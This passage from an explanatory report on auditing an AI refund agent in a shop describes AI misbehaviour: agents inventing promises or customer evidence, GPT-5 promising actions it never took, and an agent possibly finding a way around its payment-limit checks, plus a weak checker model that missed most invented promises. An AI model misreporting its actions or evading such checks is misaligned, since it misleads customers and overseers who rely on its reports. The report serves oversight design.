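The model that checked every step was also bad at noticing invented promises in the reply. It always caught one about a voucher, but in 42 attempts at the other three it succeeded only once. It approved one reply that said, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although there was no sign of a subscription. The model was small and old, and a newer one may do better. But a company may have to honour what its agent tells customers, so promises in replies deserve a separate check. Cao and colleagues also found that GPT-5 sometimes promised an action and never took it. Software could catch many such cases by comparing the refunds mentioned in replies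 with those in the payment records.

Reviewing suspicious cases finds individual mistakes but can't show how common mistakes are, since a story that fools the agent may fool the reviewer too. The shop needs a random sample that includes both refusals and exceptions to estimate how often the agent is wrong.

The auditor can't always tell whether an exception was deserved. Suppose she checks 100 exceptions and finds that 76 were deserved and 4 were not, but can't confirm the other 20. The share of undeserved exceptions is then between 4% and 24%. Reporting it as 4% would assume that every customer whose story she couldn't confirm was honest. If the unconfirmed share grows from month to month, customers may be switching to stories that nobody can check.

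### Changing the agent's authority

The shop should decide in advance which results would lead it to expand or reduce the agent's authority, and name a manager responsible for that decision. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away bad results from a system that saves it money.

Suppose 4% of exceptions are normally undeserved, and the shop checks 100 at random each week, reducing the agent's authority whenever it finds ten or more undeserved ones. If the true share stayed at 4%, the shop would reduce the agent's authority needlessly less than once in a hundred weeks. If the share rose to 15%, the shop would have about a 94% chance of noticing in a given week. Both figures assume that the auditor can always tell whether an exception was deserved. In practice the auditor would miss some undeserved ones, so the shop would notice a rise more slowly.

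Other signs can appear sooner, such as the same wording in dozens of unrelated chats or a budget that runs out by noon. If claims cluster just under the limit, customers have probably worked out what it is. The shop can respond narrowly, for example by temporarily asking for evidence of hospital stays while leaving other exceptions alone. It should also return to low limits whenever it changes the model or its instructions, and keep them until the new version has passed the same tests.

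The case for giving the agent more authority is strongest when audits find few undeserved exceptions and many wrong refusals, or when staff approve nearly every escalated case of a particular kind. Those approvals count as evidence only if the same staff also catch the invented proposals. The shop should then raise one limit at a time, perhaps from $60 to $80 for customers with a long purchase history, starting with a random half of them so that it can compare the results.

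The agent should lose its authority immediately, without waiting for a weekly sample, if it even once pays more than its limit, skips an identity check, or invents customer evidence in a proposal. The system was supposed to make the first two impossible, so either the checking program is broken or the agent has found a way around it. Invented evidence makes the system's records worthless.

A shop can withdraw the agent's permission to make exceptions more easily if it has planned for this. Because late refunds go through a separate tool, a manager can switch that tool off while the agent continues to handle ordinary returns. Late requests then go to staff, so the shop needs enough people to handle them. A shop that has dismissed everyone who could do this work will find it very hard to turn the agent off.
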